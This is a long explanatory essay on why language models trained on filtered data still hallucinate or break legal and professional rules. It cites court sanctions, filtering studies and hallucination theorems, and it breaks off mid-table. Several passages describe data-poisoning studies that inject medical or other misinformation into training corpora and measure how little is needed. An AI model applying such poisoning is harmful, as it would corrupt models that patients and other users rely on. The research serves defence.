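# Why language models trained on filtered data still make errors and break rules, and how regulated fields catch the failures

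## What filtering removes, and how leftover errors are counted

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, most of it copied from the web. They first filter out much of that text, such as spam, garbled pages, pornography and material on weapons. The finished models still state falsehoods and produce text that breaks laws, professional duties or company policies. In medicine, law and finance, this is as much a practical problem as a technical one, because someone has to be held responsible for the mistakes.

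A murder appeal in New Mexico is one example of such a mistake. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reported for Reuters that defense lawyer Stephen Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed quoted witnesses who do not exist. In September 2026, the state's supreme court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), the court listed four invented witnesses, two of them police officers, and separately listed three people to whom the brief attributed false testimony. The brief also misrepresented two of the court's earlier decisions.

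The invented witnesses never testified, so ChatGPT's training data cannot have contained any record of their testimony for a stricter filter to delete.

### What the filters can detect

Training has two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model works through the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. This step does not label sentences as true or false. It produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers and then rewarding the outputs that graders prefer. Most of the filtering discussed here happens before pretraining, when there is too much text for people to read.

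The filters that need the least computing power don't analyze meaning. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) drops pages from domains associated with adult content before any software analyzes their text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, describes a similar first step. The model's developers took 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and removed about 1% of them for banned words in the web address. They then discarded documents that were very short, very long, repetitive, or low in letters and digits. After these steps and a filter for English, 38.7 billion documents remained, roughly 15% of the original set. Such rules remove a page of menu links but let through a fluent page of medical nonsense.

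Quality classifiers, the next filter, do respond to content, but less than their name suggests. A large model scores a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for a trait such as educational value, and developers train a much smaller model to imitate those scores across the whole corpus. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three of these classifiers on 100,000 web documents. They had a language model rewrite each document in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to change only the presentation. Average scores rose for all three classifiers, in one case from 1.17 to 1.60. At a common cut-off, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. These figures are approximate because the rewriting model will have altered some content by accident, but the scores should have changed very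 little if the classifiers measured only substance.

Filters often don't score documents for truth. *CuraWeb* (2026) grades each document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and rejects any that falls short on one of the four. That step alone cut the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. A well-organized article with a wrong drug dose could pass all four checks, while a correct but clumsy forum post could fail.

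Errors remain even when filtering removes most of the data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives figures for DCLM-Baseline, an open training dataset. Rule-based cleaning left 13% of the original pool, measured in tokens, and removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier reduced that to 2.1%. These steps discarded about 98% of the pool without checking any facts.

Filters for dangerous text have a narrower target and work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that knew little about biological weapons, so they searched every document for telltale terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of the terms to need a second look. Their stricter filter deleted every flagged document, 8.42% of the pretraining set. Their milder filter used a classifier to recheck flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. On a smaller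 set of higher-quality text used for the last phase of training, this cut the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The resulting models lacked the knowledge and were hard to teach it through further training. They could still use such information when somebody put it in the prompt, which a filter on training data can't screen.

Anthropic has also used a classifier to remove weapons-related text from pretraining data, reasoning that knowledge is difficult to erase after training. OpenAI reported doing something similar for an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). In the same article, Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, complained that the companies "don't really tell you anything" about their pretraining. So outsiders know in detail how open projects filter their data, but they learn about the filters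 of the most widely used models mainly from short statements.

Some developers instead admit only approved or licensed sources, such as textbooks, journals, statutes or a firm's own manuals. They check the publisher and the license. This keeps out most junk, but it does not show whether a guideline has lapsed, a respectable journal has retracted a paper, or a statute applies in only one state.

Most of these decisions also apply to whole documents, so a good passage on a messy page is discarded with the rest of the page, which *FLUX* criticizes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for removing individual tokens instead. This saves useful text, but it still removes only what a classifier can recognize.

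Only some of the leftover error comes from bad documents. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched training corpora for the sources of models' false statements. They distinguished cases where the corpus contained the correct fact, cases where it contained a wrong or out-of-context version, and cases where it contained neither. The mix depended heavily on the subject. When models gave US senators the wrong college, the right one was commonly in the corpus. When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. By contrast, between 38% and 72% of the nonexistent software packages that models tried to import did appear in the corpus, depending on the model.

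That last result partly supports using cleaner data. But when Ravichander and colleagues read a sample of the matching documents, they found many that were sound, which a filter for false documents would have kept. In these documents, the name belonged to a file in someone's own project or to a package that has since been withdrawn. The tracing is also rough, because only one of the eight models in the software test had public training data, and the researchers searched likely substitutes for the others.

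### Two kinds of hallucination, and broken rules

People usually call a model's plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and they use the word in two senses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. As people began asking models questions without supplying a document, they also used the word for false statements about the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls output that departs from its source a "faithfulness" hallucination and a false statement about the world a "factuality" hallucination.

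A statement is often both unfaithful to its source and false. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary stating that the regulator rejected it. The New Mexico testimony was also absent from the trial record and false as a report of what happened in court.

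An answer can be true of the world and still contradict its source, though. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is then asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Whether this is an error depends on what the user wanted, so Liu and colleagues ask anyone who measures hallucination to specify the reference for truth, which parts of it the model had access to, and which source takes priority when sources conflict.

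The choice affects scores, so two careful evaluators could report different hallucination rates for the same summaries. If a summary adds a detail that the article neither states nor rules out, *HALoGEN* counts it as a hallucination because the article does not support it. Liu and colleagues would mark the same detail "unknown" and count only claims that are false by the chosen reference.

Non-compliant output breaks a rule binding the person or organization using the model, such as a law, a professional duty or a company policy, whether or not the output is false. Suppose a broker's chatbot accurately tells a customer that a fund has low fees and a strong record, and recommends buying it. If the law requires the broker to assess the customer's circumstances before recommending anything, the advice is unlawful even though it is true. It is also unlawful for a hospital assistant to disclose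 a patient's correct diagnosis to a neighbor. One false answer from Liu and colleagues is that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. That answer breaks no rule if a model gives it to someone idly curious at home.

This kind of breach is hard to filter out because it depends on how the text is used. The same sentence about the fund may be lawful in a newspaper but unlawful as personal advice, and a training document doesn't show who will later repeat the sentence, to whom, or under which regulator.

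Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) describes a California case with similar fabrications. The appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500, reasoning that whoever signs a brief is responsible for its contents, whether or not AI wrote them.

### What to divide by

Disputes about how often models err are frequently about which denominator to use for the error rate. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30, meaning it declines to answer or replies "I don't know". Its error rate is 10% if the denominator is all 100 questions, 14.3% if it is the 70 answered, and 25% if it is the 40 not answered correctly. The table compares this model with a second one that gives the same number of wrong answers.

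| Ten wrong answers as a share of | Model A: 60 right, 10 wrong, 30 declined | Model B: 85 right, 10 wrong, 5 declined |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 10% | 10% |
| attempted answers | 14.3% (10 of 70) | 10.5% (10 of 95) |
| questions not answered correctly | 25% (10 of 40) | 66.7% (10 of 15) |

The two models have the same error rate per question. When Model B gives an answer, it is slightly more likely to be right. But when Model B lacks the right answer, it guesses two times out of three, while Model A guesses only one time in four. A hospital that wants software to hand hard cases to a doctor would care about the guessing rate in the bottom row, and a headline with a single percentage may not show which row the figure comes from.

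In real evaluations, a model's error rate on the prompts it answers can be far higher than its rate over all prompts. Both rates are correct, but neither is much use without the other. One *HALoGEN* task asked for references supporting false claims, so the right response was to decline. Alpaca 7B, a small and long-outdated model, supplied references for only 3% of the prompts, and on average 72% of the references in those answers did not exist. If each refusal counts as zero, the average over all prompts is about 2%.

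The chance that a document contains an error also depends on its length. Suppose a document makes 20 factual claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.99^20, or 0.818, so 18.2% of such documents contain at least one error. With 200 claims, about as many as in a long brief, the share is 87%. For only 1% of 20-claim documents to contain an error, the rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

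The weak assumption here is that errors are independent. They tend to cluster, since a model that has invented a witness will go on to invent what the witness said. If 1% of claims are false, 20% of 20-claim documents would contain an error if no document had more than one, but only 1% would if the errors filled whole documents. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports at least 46 hallucinations in one Florida lawyer's filings, which would add at least 46 to a count of false claims but only one to a count of sanctioned lawyers. For a court, the document is usually the natural unit to count, because one invented case is enough to make a filing sanctionable.

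The residual error rate is the share of outputs still wrong after a given safeguard. It also needs careful interpretation, because a safeguard that makes a model decline more often can lower the errors per question without making the remaining answers more reliable.

People disagree about which safeguard deserves the most effort, and their views correspond to the stages at which errors can enter. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort the causes of error into data, training and inference, which is when the model produces its answer. One view is that errors come mainly from the text, so developers should select, correct and license it with more care. Another is that a model rewarded for answering will guess even after training on flawless text, so the training and grading have to change. A third is that some errors will get through whatever developers do, so whoever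 deploys a model must check its output and make a named person answerable for it.

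## The view that better training data is the main remedy

The argument for putting data first is that a base model learns its facts from its training text, so that text largely determines what it knows and which mistakes it repeats. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford write that "model capabilities directly distill their training corpora". Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone who studies medical models, warns in an article from the hospital system that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data".

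Another argument for filtering data before training is that developers struggle to remove what a model has already learned, and further training often undoes the safeguards they add later. O'Brien and colleagues, writing about dangerous knowledge, conclude that "eliminating concerning data from pretraining should be the first step". The same reasoning would apply to false statements, which may be easier to leave out than to train away.

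### Small amounts of false text

The best-known test of how bad text spreads is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which Daniel Alber, Oermann and colleagues at New York University published in Nature Medicine in January 2025. They picked 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which TechSpot reports were mentioned more than 14 million times in the Pile, a public training dataset. The team had an OpenAI model write 150,000 articles of medical misinformation, put some of them into the Pile in place of real text, and trained new models on the result. Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a repost of a New Scientist article, reports that there were six models, similar in design to GPT-3, and that medical experts reviewed 5,400 samples of their output.

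In the tests that altered more of the data, the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields, according to TechSpot. The models then produced more harmful content on the altered topics and on medical topics the researchers had not altered. One false claim was that metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, treats asthma.

The team then replaced much smaller shares of the training data with vaccine misinformation. When they replaced 0.01%, over 10% of answers contained wrong information, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a partial repost of an Ars Technica report. When they replaced 0.001%, over 7% of answers were still harmful. Replacing a tenth as much data lowered the share of bad answers by only about a third. Some of those answers would probably have been bad anyway, since models trained on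 unaltered data also make mistakes.

In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes the researchers' own figure of a 4.8% increase in harmful content after they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens. That figure is a change from the uncorrupted model, while the 7% is a share of answers, so the two need not conflict. The evidence for the smallest dose is not overwhelming. Carew, a physician who summarized the study for other doctors, gives a p-value of 0.038, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 times in 100. Carew also notes that the team used only one training dataset.

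Two other results support fixing the data at the source. The corrupted models scored about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on those scores would not have noticed the problem. The team also tried to repair the corrupted models with different prompts, further training on instructions, and retrieved documents, but none of these helped.

But the study also shows how thorough a filter would have to be. At the lowest dose, only one token in 100,000 was false, and the false articles were written in the fluent prose that quality classifiers score highly. TechSpot notes that even the curated medical literature describes treatments that doctors have since abandoned. As a remedy, Alber's team developed a check on finished answers that compares medical statements with a database of known relationships. NYU Langone reports that it caught 91.9% of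 the harmful content in a simulation.

False training text can also affect decisions in ways that a direct question doesn't reveal. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on false facts such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each. In direct comparisons of the two capitals, the models favored the false one in 95.8% to 100% of tests. The researchers then had a simple program pick the capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on the true statements. Its overall accuracy fell further, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers could lead it to a third city. Later training on the truth restored the correct facts but didn't repair the decisions,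 which is a reason to keep errors out from the start.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on these posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Results for the original posts varied widely between training runs, from 2 of 12 answers to 8 of 12.

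The researchers corrected the count in the posts to 24 but kept the wording about arrests, and the models still generated claims that the arrests had happened. The wrong number was therefore not the main problem, and a filter that checked only figures would have let the corrected posts through.

### How junk slows learning

A second argument for cleaner data is that useless text, even if it contains nothing false, makes it harder for a model to learn from useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with invented people. They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, wrote short biographies from these facts, and trained models only on these biographies. Because they generated the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits of information the biographies contained and estimate how many a model had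 stored.

A model trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the model), while one trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, even a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

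The researchers then added junk to the training data. Useful biographies now supplied one token in eight, and the rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the same person rarely appeared twice. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model's capacity for useful facts fell by up to a factor of 20.

More training recovered most of the loss. With 300 appearances of each useful fact, capacity was a third of what 100 appearances had achieved without junk. It was lower by a factor of 1.5 with 600 appearances and 1.3 with 1,000, although the 1,000-appearance run took 80 times as much training as the junk-free one. The junk mainly slowed the models' learning of everything else. It did not use up their memory, as people sometimes say, because they learned almost nothing from it.

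The type of junk also matters. When the researchers used junk facts about only 1,000 people, so that the same facts kept recurring, the junk did no harm. The harmful junk came from a pool so large that each fact appeared at most once. On the real web, product serial numbers might be junk of this kind. Web filters are good at catching repetition, but a tidy page of rare, useless facts could easily pass.

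Developers may not need to delete the junk, either. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every paragraph from Wikipedia. The 20-fold loss shrank to 2-fold, and it disappeared when each biography appeared 300 times. The model learned to favor text with this label without being told it was useful. Since the biographies contained no errors, the experiment measures how much a model learns but not how often it will say something false.

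Li had also worked on phi-1, a famous early attempt to train a model on clean text. Microsoft researchers described this programming model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, in the 2023 paper *Textbooks Are All You Need*. They trained it on selected code and on textbook-style lessons that another model had written. Phi-1 did better on short coding problems than many larger models of its time, and it helped make model-written text a normal part of training data. It is now mainly of historical interest, and coding tests are weak evidence of whether a model gets its facts right.

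### Removing a whole subject

The clearest successes for filtering come from experiments that removed an entire subject. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biology relevant to weapons. Rathi and Radford removed text about medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Each team compared models trained from scratch with and without the removed text.

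| Experiment | Model size | Test score on the removed subject | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | "medium" | fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing gives 25%) | no significant drop; mathematics results noisy |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | fell from about 50% to near 25%, the score from guessing | little change with the milder filter; slight loss of general knowledge with the stricter one |
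| Rathi and Radford | up to 1.8 billion parameters | near guessing on two sets of medical exam questions | slight loss in biology |

The 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report is in the margin over guessing. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 percentage points above guessing and the filtered model 5.8, so the raw score fell by 2.9 points. That drop is well outside the reported error of 0.4 points on each score, but even the unfiltered model showed little knowledge of the subject, and the filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's small margin.

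Choosing the filter was difficult. Anthropic's researchers compared several classifiers on documents written by a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, did best but cost too much to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller model trained on labeled examples did almost as well. The researchers combined the two in a two-step filter, but a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons test than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the model-written documents. A classifier's score on a test set is therefore weak evidence of how filtering with it will affect a model.

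O'Brien and colleagues got a much larger effect. Their filter screened more than 400 million documents and added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models scored below the unfiltered one even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. Safeguards added to a finished model failed much sooner, in some cases after training on unrelated text from Wikipedia. The researchers call their filtered models resistant, but they don't expect the effect to survive unlimited training on good material.

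Filters of this kind also discard a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that removed over 8% of the training data. Of the documents it removed, 44% were harmful (its precision), and it caught 98% of all the harmful documents (its recall). If such a filter removed 8% of a corpus of 400 million documents, it would discard about 18 million harmless ones and miss about 290,000 harmful ones.

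Those missed documents would be about 0.08% of the remaining corpus, or 80 times the smallest share of false text that had a measurable effect in Alber's study. The comparison is loose, because a document on a dangerous subject isn't misinformation, and a few leftover documents may be too little to teach a model a difficult field, while a single false claim about a drug is much easier to learn. This suggests that a filter that prevents a model from learning a subject may still let through enough false text to cause errors.

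Rathi and Radford tried to discard less text by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their most quoted figure is a 7,000-fold slowdown for the largest model, which means that an unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the computing power in pretraining to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did. The figure does not measure the effort needed to teach the filtered model medicine afterwards. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold.

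Rathi and Radford measured relearning separately and found a much smaller gap. They compared filtering with unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. To catch up with an unfiltered model on medical text, the model with tokens removed needed 13 times as much medical training text as the model that had gone through unlearning. The model with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. These results also depend on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately added labeling mistakes, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but in the experiments this also lowered performance on everything else.

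Filtering can be more effective when developers also change how they train the model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and periodically adjusted it to make it worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did.

All of these models learned less about a subject, which is different from making fewer mistakes about it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still answered health questions. One answer included the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another listed cancer and heart disease as possible explanations for dry lips. A model with no medical knowledge will still produce medical sentences unless developers train it to decline. That training worked well with token filtering. The token-filtered model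 refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training, and it kept answering ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

A hospital needs a model that has learned medicine correctly, so removing the whole subject from the training data would not work. None of the three experiments tested whether deleting false statements about a subject makes a model more accurate on that subject.

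O'Brien and colleagues also asked the filtered models questions with and without a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt. Without the abstract, the models were close to guessing, but with it they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. A company could therefore keep the knowledge out of the model itself and give trusted users access to it through a restricted library. But careful pretraining won't protect a law firm from an outdated or confidential document that someone pastes into a question.

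### What filtering takes away

Filtering can damage other abilities, and the effects are hard to predict. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the filters, the sources and the age of the text. The models are small and old by current standards, but few public studies have compared so many choices.

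Quality filtering mostly helped. The mildest filter removed 9% of a web dataset but still raised average performance on question answering by 2.5%. The gains were largest for academic and biomedical questions, at over 6%, while performance on questions about books fell. Quality filtering also made the models produce more toxic text. Books may be part of the reason, since the classifier rated them highly and they contain a lot of profanity and sexual content.

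Filtering out toxic text made the models produce less of it, but also made them worse at recognizing it, which matters to a company that wants to use a model to moderate comments. The models also became worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. The strictest filter removed 39% of the text and lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues note that some of this loss may come from having less training data.

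Toxicity is harder to filter out than medicine. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained without medical text can tell medical words apart from others because it has hardly seen them. Toxic text, however, mostly uses ordinary words, which a model will have seen in harmless sentences whatever the filter removes. Many rule violations in law and finance look more like toxicity, since unlawful investment advice, for example, has no separate vocabulary for a filter to remove.

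Longpre and colleagues also have evidence against training only on specialist sources. Performance on academic questions rose by 2.2% when they removed academic papers from the Pile, but fell by 5.9% when they removed the general web crawl. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the crawl was about twice as large, but the researchers think that broad web text covers many academic topics from several angles. Removing biomedical papers lowered performance on biomedical questions by 5.8%, and removing the web crawl lowered it by 4.6%. A developer who trained a medical model only on approved journals would lose text that helps the model answer medical questions.

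Even a carefully chosen corpus goes out of date. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and tested them on news, Twitter posts and scientific papers from different years. The models did worse as the number of years between the training text and the test text grew, and further training on examples from the same year as the test did not fully correct this. A collection of statutes that was accurate in 2022 will contain errors today because legislatures have since changed the law.

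## The view that errors come from how models are trained and graded

According to a proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), a base model would still produce falsehoods even if filtering removed every false statement from its training text. The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact and that the model writes without a prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which defines a hallucination as a plausible false statement, extends the proof to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". It also argues that developers then grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

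### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues ask how often a model that does well at pretraining must err. Their proof is limited to such models because some others make no errors. A model that always replies "I don't know" is never wrong, and neither is one that recites error-free training documents at random. Both fall far short of the aim of pretraining, which is a model whose output matches the full range of text its training data was drawn from, including text it hasn't seen.

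The method uses the model that writes statements as a judge of whether statements are valid. It divides all the plausible statements on a subject into a valid set V and an error set E, which contain |V| and |E| statements. The training text contains only statements from V. The error rate is the probability that the model produces a statement from E.

The model can then be tested on telling valid statements from errors. Half the test items are valid statements, sampled in proportion to how often they appear in the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as rejected otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that are wrongly accepted or rejected.

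The model accepts an error only if its probability of writing that error is above 1/|E|. Half the test is spread evenly over the |E| errors, so each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, which is half that threshold. The rate at which the model writes accepted errors is therefore at least double their contribution to the misclassification rate.

The model rejects a valid statement when it gives that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|. If the rejected valid statements make up 30% of the training text, they make up 15% of the test. A model that has learned the overall pattern of its training text will also produce statements with probabilities this low about 30% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the 30% must be errors.

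The word "about" in that argument hides a possible gap, which Kalai and colleagues call δ (delta). It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the training text that does. Adding the accepted errors to the rejected valid statements gives their first theorem:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The minimum error rate given by the formula can be very close to the actual rate, as the example of one person's birthday shows. One date is valid and the other 364 are wrong. A model whose training data doesn't include the date gives each day a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so every date is classified as wrong, including the valid one. The misclassification rate is therefore 50%, and δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual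 error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

For a model that answers many different questions, the term |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The rest of the formula stays the same.

### Why ordinary pretraining keeps δ small

The theorem would be uninformative if δ were usually large. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss with a very simple adjustment.

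The loss on a piece of text is −log of the probability the model gave it, and training lowers the average loss. For example, statements above the threshold might make up 70% of a model's output but only 60% of the training text. If we multiply the probabilities of all those statements by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the average loss at s = 1 is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, which is δ. The slope is positive, so making s slightly smaller than 1 reduces the loss. At a minimum of the loss, this slope is zero, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

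A small δ is a weak form of calibration that a model can achieve with little information. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but not very useful. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which both papers reproduce, are consistent with the argument. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its success rate well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. The charts use a different measure from δ, so they illustrate the argument without testing it.

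The formula also implies that a model that can't distinguish valid statements from invalid ones can avoid writing invalid ones only if δ is large. To prevent these errors, post-training therefore has to undo some of the calibration that pretraining produced.

### Facts that appear only once

The misclassification rate is high for facts that no rule connects to other facts, which Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary. For example, a model can't infer from the rest of a corpus that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, but it can learn to compare two numbers it has never seen together.

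To estimate how many arbitrary facts a model has missed, both papers use an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a fifth of the birthday examples in a corpus concern people whose birthdays appear there exactly once. Then about a fifth of new examples from the same source will concern people whose birthdays don't appear at all. Training tells the model nothing about those dates, so it judges them no better than a coin toss would. Its misclassification rate is at least about half their share, and doubling it gives back the full share. This leads to the second theorem, which holds with at least 99% probability:

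error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate is the share of training examples that state a fact appearing exactly once in the training data. The term min|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The numerator above it is 2 because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". N is the number of training examples, and the term containing N allows for an unlucky sample.

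With a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, the 2/364 term subtracts 0.5 percentage points. With 10 million examples, the sampling term subtracts another 4.2 points, so the error rate must be at least 15.3% minus δ. With a billion examples, the sampling term falls to 0.5 points and the minimum rises to 18.9% minus δ. With 100,000 examples, the sampling term is 33 points, which is more than the singleton rate, so the formula gives no useful minimum.

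Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorizes every birthday it has seen and picks a random date when it answers about anyone else. With a billion examples, its error rate is at most just under 20%, so no proof could raise the 18.9% lower bound by much.

The percentages are shares of examples, not of people. If 1,000 examples include 200 people who appear once each and 80 who appear ten times each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 71% of the people are singletons. Likewise, the error rate applies to questions that arrive in the same proportions as the training examples. If users ask about obscure people more often than the corpus mentions them, the model will do worse.

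A training example whose answer is "I don't know" doesn't count as a singleton, even if its question appears nowhere else. A corpus with more such answers would therefore have a lower singleton rate and a lower minimum error rate. But people rarely write on the web that they don't know a stranger's birthday, so a base model has few such examples to imitate.

### Errors that rare facts don't explain

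The singleton argument covers fewer cases than people often assume. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles appear many times, in reference lists, indexes and authors' own web pages. They see no statistical reason for a model to invent article titles, although it may lack the capacity to store all the real ones. The same should apply to well-known court decisions.

They also find no clear statistical argument for errors about a document the user supplied, since a statement can be checked against the document. So the singleton bound explains why a model might get a stranger's birthday wrong, but not why ChatGPT invented witnesses in the New Mexico murder appeal when it had the transcript.

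The first theorem is broader because it applies whatever the reason for poor judgment. One reason is that the model is badly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. These models process text as tokens, such as "SEE", rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. Models can also judge poorly when a question takes too much computation, as decrypting a secure message without the key does, or when it is unlike anything in the training text.

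A model can also answer wrongly when it has learned the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. One example describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offers Einstein and Fermi as answers. A model may still choose Einstein because so much of its training text links him with relativity. In many cases the models chose the wrong scientist even though they correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts. These facts are well known, so adding more copies of them to the training data might not help, and might even strengthen the association that caused the error.

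The theorems also depend on what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper on the same framework, notes that Kalai and Vempala's original version defines facts as statements that belong to the source of the training documents. If that source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks is a hallucination. Someone applying the bound to a hospital's approved library would count statements missing from the library as hallucinations, though some of them may be good medicine.

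### Changing how often facts appear

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the link between singletons and errors in models small enough to control. The researchers began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training example listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year from the film database IMDb. The researchers trained each model on 10,000 examples and varied how often the same film facts recurred. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50%.

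That is roughly half a point of error for each point of singletons. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models also became less calibrated as singletons increased, which lowers the theorem's minimum error rate. But it means the singleton rate alone poorly predicts a particular model's error rate. Miao and Kearns found that the numerical relationship changed with the model's type and size and with the data, so they rely only on its direction.

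They then further trained four older language models on invented biographies, keeping the singleton rate fixed and repeating a few training examples to make the models overconfident. For T5-Small, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each during the last third of training. Hallucinations in freely written biographies fell by roughly 40%, probably because the model came to favor facts it had learned well over uncertain ones. Its accuracy when asked for a specific fact stayed about the same after the change, while the accuracy of an otherwise identical model trained without the repetition kept slowly improving.

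The timing had opposite effects in different models:

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
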